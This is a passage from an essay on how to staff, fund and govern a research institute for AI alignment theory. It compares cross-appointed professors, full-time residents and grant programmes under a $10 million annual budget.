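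An institute should also employ one or two people who know proof assistants well. AI systems can now write many formal proofs, so these people would spend most of their time on the theorem statements. Suppose a theorist wants to prove that an honest debater always wins against an opponent limited to a million steps of computing. A careless formal version might let the honest debater's program be chosen after the question. A program that prints the right answer and a prepared argument would then count as a legitimate debater, although nobody could have written it without already knowing the answer. The proof assistant would accept the theorem, but the result would have almost no bearing on real systems. Catching this error takes someone who understands both the software and complexity theory. The same person could maintain the institute's library of formal definitions, since proofs often stop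 working when the proof assistant or the libraries they rely on are updated.

Hiring anyone permanently for a single technique would be unwise. In 2009 the Broad laid off sequencing staff whose skills new machines had made unnecessary, and AI may do the same to the skills of people who write formal proofs or routine code. The institute can protect its technical staff by promising continued employment and expecting their work to change. This favours hiring engineers who are curious about alignment itself, because they will want to learn whatever replaces their present task.

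Few theorists need a computer centre. Flatiron's basement can power and cool 250 kilowatts of equipment. A server with eight of the processors used to train AI can draw 10 kilowatts, so a room like that could run about 25 of them. That would be plenty for experiments on small models but far too few to train anything like the strongest ones. An institute unsure of its needs would do better to rent processors at first, since it can stop paying when an experiment ends, and to buy only if it keeps them busy all year. Either way, it needs someone like Flatiron's computing staff, because a theorist who has to spend a month learning to run a job on 64 processors will probably not run it.

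Spending on AI models is less predictable. A theorist may spend almost nothing one month and a great deal the next, when a system is searching for a proof. Resolution has set aside part of its grant for computing as needed, and other institutes could keep a similar shared reserve. The engineers should avoid building everything around one company's system. The Broad's staff bore the consequences when its partnership with Microsoft ended, and an AI company can change its prices, withdraw a model or limit access for security reasons at short notice. Tools that work with several companies' models and with public-weight models would cost more to write but would be much harder for any one supplier to shut off.

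The institute also has to decide who directs the engineers. At the Broad, grants help to pay for a platform's time, which gives researchers some reason to request only what they need. If engineers were free to theorists without project grants, the most persuasive theorists might take up all of the engineers' time. But if each group had to pay, most would choose another theorist over half of an engineer's time. A central team of three or four engineers seems about right for an institute with a dozen theorists. With a smaller team, the institute could lose most of its knowledge of its own code when one engineer resigned. A scientist who understands the theory should lead the team and choose among requests, and each engineer should have some time for their own research and be a co-author on the papers they make possible.

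Pay will be harder to settle than it was at Flatiron, because the companies that want alignment engineers are among the richest employers in the world, and no nonprofit can match their salaries. But an institute can offer several years of salary funded in advance, which Eddy's staff lacked, and some engineers will prefer that to higher pay from a company whose work they would rather check.

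## Designing an institute for alignment theory on a fixed budget

A founder with $10 million a year for alignment theory could pay for about two dozen researchers and a few engineers, compared with the 40 to 80 people Resolution hopes to employ. The founder should choose the research problems first, because they determine which university departments could help, which in turn determines which contracts are possible.

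### Choosing problems and a partner

Resolution knows of no single approach to alignment that is highly likely to succeed, so it plans to pursue many at once. If four agendas each had an independent 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 34%. But agendas in alignment theory often rest on the same assumptions about training, so they may fail together. Dividing two dozen people among four agendas would also leave six in each group, half of them postdoctoral researchers. Three groups of eight seem a reasonable compromise. Debate, learning theory and heuristic arguments would go well together, because Resolution's founders have named specific gaps that each could fill for the others. The founders also expect that one group may notice obstacles the others have missed.

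The founder should phrase each problem so that an outsider could recognise an answer. "Make debate reliable" is too vague, but a complexity theorist could start within a week on "When can an honest debater beat a dishonest one with ten times as much computing power?" Some problems cannot yet be stated this precisely. In a September 2026 job advertisement, *Research Scientist, Philosophy Program*, Resolution sought philosophers to work out, among other things, which of the ordinary meanings of honesty a model should follow. A small institute could afford one such philosopher and should probably hire one, because AI systems are improving faster at proving theorems than at choosing definitions.

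An institute working on complexity or learning theory can look for a partner in a computer science or statistics department. The main benefit is access to students, but professors also know how to supervise research, a skill that is becoming more valuable. When Timaeus (2026) advertised for staff in the spring, AI assistants were already writing code and doing many of its calculations and experiments, and its main difficulty was checking and directing their work. Timaeus compared this to supervising graduate students and favoured applicants with experience of it.

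The founder doesn't need to ask the university for much at first. If one department agrees to appoint the institute's senior theorists as adjunct professors, they can supervise doctoral students without the university and the institute splitting their salaries. Jointly funded posts can wait until the department has seen some of the institute's work.

The founder also has to decide how much to pay to have people in one place. Timaeus let staff work remotely but paid a 25% bonus to those at its hubs in Berkeley, London and Melbourne. Some of the bonus presumably covered higher rents, so it overstates how much Timaeus valued having staff work together. An institute could let a whole group work in another city without much harm to that group, but it would lose the exchange between groups that was the reason for having three.

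### Contracts and ways out

Perimeter offers one model for funding a shared post in the long run. Under the University of Guelph's *Assistant Professor in Physics*, the professor splits their time equally between Guelph and Perimeter, and Perimeter pays half the salary for six years, plus a stipend and money for research and travel. If a review then goes well, Perimeter expects to offer a new associate post of one day a week, with the rest of the professor's time spent at Guelph.

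The institute's large payments stop after six years, about when a university usually decides on tenure and its permanent commitment starts. The department gets a new professor at half price for those six years, and the institute can then spend the money on someone else. But the institute loses most of the professor's time just when tenure would let them take more risks. An alignment institute should be able to offer a second half-time term to anyone whose work is going well. The contract should also fix the number of courses the professor teaches.

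Senior residents could have rolling contracts with three years' notice, and postdoctoral researchers could have fixed three-year terms. Three years' notice for twelve senior residents comes to about $11 million in salaries and benefits, more than the institute's annual budget. The founder would have to either save that sum before hiring or persuade the funder to guarantee it in writing. A guarantee costs the funder nothing unless the institute closes or ends people's posts, and it lets the institute start work a year earlier.

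### Engineers, governance and review

An institute with a dozen senior theorists needs about four technical staff, whose careers should be as good as the theorists'. Rubin and O'Shea noted that three-quarters of Janelia's research staff with six-figure salaries were not group leaders. A founder could put engineers and theorists on one pay scale, so nobody has to become a theorist to earn more.

The director should choose people, and the head of each group should choose how to tackle its problem. The university should have a say only over adjunct appointments and students. Someone also needs the power to delay a paper that might help people build more dangerous systems. Resolution publishes openly by default, subject to a review for this risk. In a small institute, two people from different groups could do this review, since a group is a poor judge of its own paper.

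Hiring is hard when few applicants have worked on alignment. Resolution pays applicants to take a timed work test. A founder could ask a mathematician new to the field to read a paper on debate and propose the next theorem to try. The answer would give the founder evidence of the applicant's judgement that letters from former colleagues can't provide.

The founder should fix the date of the first full review before hiring anyone. The end of the fourth year would suit agendas that run for four or five years, with a shorter review after 18 months to check whether AI systems have made any of the problems too easy. If the founder expects superintelligence within three years, the 18-month review has to be the main one.

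At the start, each group should write down one result that would justify continuing its agenda and one that would make it stop. The review panel could have two outside mathematicians, someone who trains AI models for a living, and a critic of the agenda. Each agenda should close unless a majority of the panel votes to continue it. The panel should judge the agendas and not the researchers, who would keep their contracts either way.

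### Three designs for $10 million a year

To compare designs, the founder needs salary figures. The American Statistical Association's *2025-2026 Academic Salary Survey* gives a median nine-month salary of $177,391 for full professors in American statistics departments. The EDU Ledger's *Faculty Salaries Show Modest Gains but Remain Below Prepandemic Levels* gives a similar average, $181,273, for full professors at doctoral universities in 2024–25. At the same rate over twelve months, $177,391 becomes about $236,500, close to the $236,000 that Resolution pays at the lowest level it advertises for research scientists. Mathematicians earn less, with a median of $132,518 for full professors, though the survey included only 27 of them.

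For postdoctoral researchers, the same survey gives a median salary of $73,771 for statisticians in non-faculty jobs up to two years after their doctorates, but that median is based on only 13 people. MATS (2026) pays fellows who extend their stay $7,680 a month, or about $92,000 a year, and adds $8,000 a month for computing. The MATS pay figure is safer to budget with for an institute in an expensive city.

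The amounts below are assumptions, built from those prices.

| Item | Assumed cost per year | How it is made up |
|---|---|---|
| Senior theorist, full-time | $400,000 | $236,000 salary, 30% for benefits, $96,000 for computing |
| Postdoctoral researcher | $220,000 | $92,000 salary, 30% for benefits, $96,000 for computing |
| Professor at half time | $200,000 | Half the cost of a senior theorist |
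| External professor, one day a week | $100,000 | A fifth of the cost of a senior theorist, plus $20,000 for travel and housing |
| Shared costs | $2.5 million | Four engineers at $307,000, plus the director, administration, rent and reviews |

The 30% matches the premium Timaeus paid contractors instead of benefits. The travel money and the shared costs other than engineers are guesses. After shared costs, $7.5 million remains for researchers, and each design below spends about $7.4 million of it. A research year means one person working full-time on the institute's problems for a year, and a postdoctoral researcher's year counts the same as a professor's.

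| | Half-time cross-appointments | Full-time residents on term appointments | Resident core with external faculty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior people | 24 professors | 12 residents | 6 residents and 30 external professors |
| Postdoctoral researchers | 12 | 12 | 9 |
| Research years bought per year | 24 | 24 | 21 |
| Months until the first person starts | 16 | 3 | 3 |
| Owed to senior staff if every agenda fails after three years | $11 million | $11 million | $5.5 million |
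| Endowment to pay the whole budget | $200 million | $200 million | $200 million |
| Endowment to pay senior salaries only | $74 million | $74 million | $37 million |

Twenty-four half-time cross-appointed professors cost the same as 12 full-time residents, because both add up to 12 full-time positions. The main difference is that the residents carry more risk, since only the professors would still have a job if the institute collapsed.

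The starting times assume that the institute already exists and is funded. Guelph advertised its shared post in March 2025 for a start as early as July, less than four months later, but it already had an arrangement with Perimeter. The 16 months include an assumed year for negotiating a first agreement with a university. Timaeus closed its first round of applications on 30 April, planned to make its first offers by late May and wanted people to start by June. Adding a month for advertising gives three months for a resident. External professors can start almost as quickly. By Jackson's dates, MAISI allowed about four months between its founding and its first semester.

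The sums owed assume the institute closes all its agendas three years after people start. By then the professors have three years left on six-year contracts like Guelph's, the residents are entitled to three years' notice, and the terms of the external faculty and postdoctoral researchers are ending. If only one of three agendas failed, the institute would owe about a third as much, and less if people moved to another group. If the twelve residents had eight-year terms like Arc's, they would have five years left, and the amount owed for them would rise to about $18 million.

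The endowment figures are based on a payout of 5% a year. The Broad's rule uses 4.7%, and at 4%, endowing the whole budget would take $250 million. Endowing only senior salaries is a more realistic goal. With $74 million, an institute could promise permanent half-salaries to 24 professors or permanent full salaries to 12 residents, and raise the rest of its budget each year.

These prices may be too low to attract residents. OpenAI's *Researcher, Alignment* lists a salary of $295,000 to $500,000 plus equity, and even the bottom of that range is well above $236,000. If the institute had to pay $346,000, Resolution's next level, it could afford about nine senior residents instead of twelve and would get 21 research years annually instead of 24. Professors with a university post might accept an academic salary because they keep their tenure.

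MAISI relies more heavily on visitors than any of these designs. According to Hemmadi, it plans to host up to 30 professors. At the prices above, their salaries, benefits and computing would cost about $4.5 million a semester if MAISI paid them in full, so its initial $10 million would last about two semesters, not counting housing and permanent staff. Each semester would provide about 11 research years, but few of the professors would still be there a year later.

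### Three years or fifteen

Residents are the best choice if the useful horizon is three years, because they start soonest. Over that period, the cross-appointments would provide 40 research years, the core with external faculty 57, and the residents 66. This overstates the total for all three designs, because it assumes that everyone in a given kind of post starts when the first person does. Even if the institute could afford only nine senior residents, they and the postdoctoral researchers would provide about 58 research years.

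During the 16 months before the professors start, the institute with cross-appointments would save nearly $10 million of its research budget. It could set that money aside for the $11 million it might later owe, or use it to fund outside researchers in the meantime.

Over fifteen years, the delay matters little, but students add many research years. Assume that each half-time professor and each resident supervises one alignment student at a time, that half of the external professors do too, and that universities pay the students. A student who starts in the second year graduates in the seventh, and a successor graduates in the twelfth. If half of the graduates stay in alignment research, each student position adds about six research years by the end of the fifteenth year, although other employers will pay for most of them.

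| Research years | Within 3 years | Within 15 years, institute staff only | Within 15 years, including former students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-time cross-appointments | 40 | 330 | 470 |
| Full-time residents | 66 | 355 | 425 |
| Resident core with external faculty | 57 | 310 | 435 |

The cross-appointments go from last to first, overtaking the residents in about the eleventh year. The core with external faculty and the residents are too close to rank with such rough assumptions. The count for cross-appointments also assumes that whenever a professor drops to one day a week, as at Guelph, the institute immediately uses the freed money to appoint someone new.

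Cross-appointments have a long-run advantage because they provide 24 supervisors instead of 12. If each resident had an adjunct post and took two students, the residents would reach about 500 research years and rank first on both horizons. Two students are a modest load for someone who does not teach courses. A founder who can get the adjunct posts still has two good reasons to split salaries, to recruit people who will not give up tenure and to protect them if the institute fails, but neither requires splitting every post.

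### Reasons to build no hybrid at all

The simplest alternative is to give the money to an existing organisation such as Resolution, which has a director, offices and a hiring process. Because experienced researchers are scarce, another $10 million institute that tried to recruit them might mostly raise salaries. A new institute is worth building only if it can bring in people Resolution is unlikely to hire, such as professors who won't resign and promising newcomers who need a mentor. A hybrid suits both groups better than a standalone nonprofit does.

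A standalone nonprofit can get some of the benefits of a hybrid without a formal university partner. Timaeus announced a fellows programme for tenured faculty and senior researchers who would contribute to its work while keeping their existing posts. If enough professors accept such offers, a joint contract with a university adds little except access to students. A standalone nonprofit can also meet AI companies' security requirements more easily than a hybrid can.

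A funder can make grants to existing faculty without creating an institute. In February 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) reported that the Canadian research organisation CIFAR had funded four alignment projects that drew on fields such as game theory, statistics and physics. Each received $165,000 for one year, with a possible extension. At that price, $10 million a year would pay for 60 projects, before the cost of choosing them. Each grant would cover one postdoctoral researcher's salary and benefits, with about $45,000 left over. If every professor used the grant this way, $10 million would buy up to 60 research years a year, two and a half times as many as any of the three designs. Supporting independent young researchers costs slightly more. At the rates MATS pays for stipends and computing, $10 million would support about 53 people for a year.

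Grants have less of an advantage than the number of research years suggests. Most of the people would be at the start of their careers, and many of their supervisors would be new to alignment. Nobody would make the 60 groups build on each other's results, and no engineers would be on hand to test those results. One-year grants also favour work likely to succeed quickly. MATS (2026) has responded to this last problem with a residency that supports a researcher's own agenda for 6 to 24 months, because it holds that foundational problems often need years of sustained work, but even 24 months is short for the hardest of these problems.

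Grants are better when a founder does not know which discipline will produce the useful ideas, or has not found a director with good judgement. An institute is better when a few people need to work together every day for years. A founder who is unsure could spend the first year on grants while negotiating with a university, then offer posts to the grant-holders who did the best work. The negotiation would take that long anyway, and the founder would learn more about the candidates than a hiring committee could.

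### Signs of failure

Split posts often turn into full-time university posts gradually, as the professor joins one more committee, then a second laboratory. The professor shared by Perimeter and the University of Waterloo will also belong to an AI laboratory set up with foundation money, and is expected to contribute to an AI campus in Germany. Each commitment may be worthwhile, but they all take time from the same week. The institute should record how many days each professor is present and whether they are still working on its problems. If all 24 professors gave one day a week instead of two and a half, the cross-appointments would provide about 375 research years over fifteen years and fall from first place to last. When attendance stays below the agreed level for a year, the institute can offer to pay for a replacement lecturer. If the department refuses, the institute should convert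 the post to one day a week and spend the difference on a resident.

A research agenda that should have ended can be hard to spot because its members keep publishing. One warning sign is a plan to generalise this year's theorems next year, with no mention of who would use them. Another is a group that has lost no members and changed none of its assumptions in three years. Fixed closing dates help, but panels will still renew weak agendas if closing one leaves people with nothing to do. The founder could reserve a tenth of the budget, $1 million a year, for new problems that anyone on the staff can propose. Members of a failing group would then have other work to move to, and might leave before the panel meets.

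A funder can end up deciding an institute's research without giving any instructions. Researchers start to describe their work in the funder's terms, or the director checks a controversial appointment with the funder first. An institute with one funder should ask for three years' funding, or $30 million, in advance and a board that the funder can't dismiss. It should also aim to get at least half its income elsewhere by the fifth year. UK AISI's Alignment Project similarly had several backers, including the Canadian AI Safety Institute, Schmidt Sciences, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic. Resolution expects that the OpenAI Foundation and a stock-market listing by Anthropic may bring a lot of new money into AI safety. An institute that replaced its single philanthropic funder with those sources would depend on the fortunes of companies it might need to criticise, so it should cap the combined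 share of its income that comes from them.

If no outside mathematician can judge the work, only the institute's friends will review it. The institute will keep asking the same few reviewers, or outsiders will confirm a proof but have no opinion on whether the theorem matters. Training more mathematicians to judge the work can help. The Sydney Mathematical Research Institute held its focus period on AI safety partly because many mathematicians wanted to contribute but had no clear way to start. Bringing in ten professors for six weeks would cost about $350,000 in salaries and benefits, plus travel. Outside money may also help, since the Simons Foundation plans an open call for proposals for its workshops on AI-assisted results, according to NDTV's *Simons Foundation, Anthropic, OpenAI Commit Rs 142 Crore To Help Mathematicians* (2026). If ten good mathematicians spend six weeks on a problem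 and still can't tell what would count as solving it, the group should rewrite the problem before trying to prove anything more.
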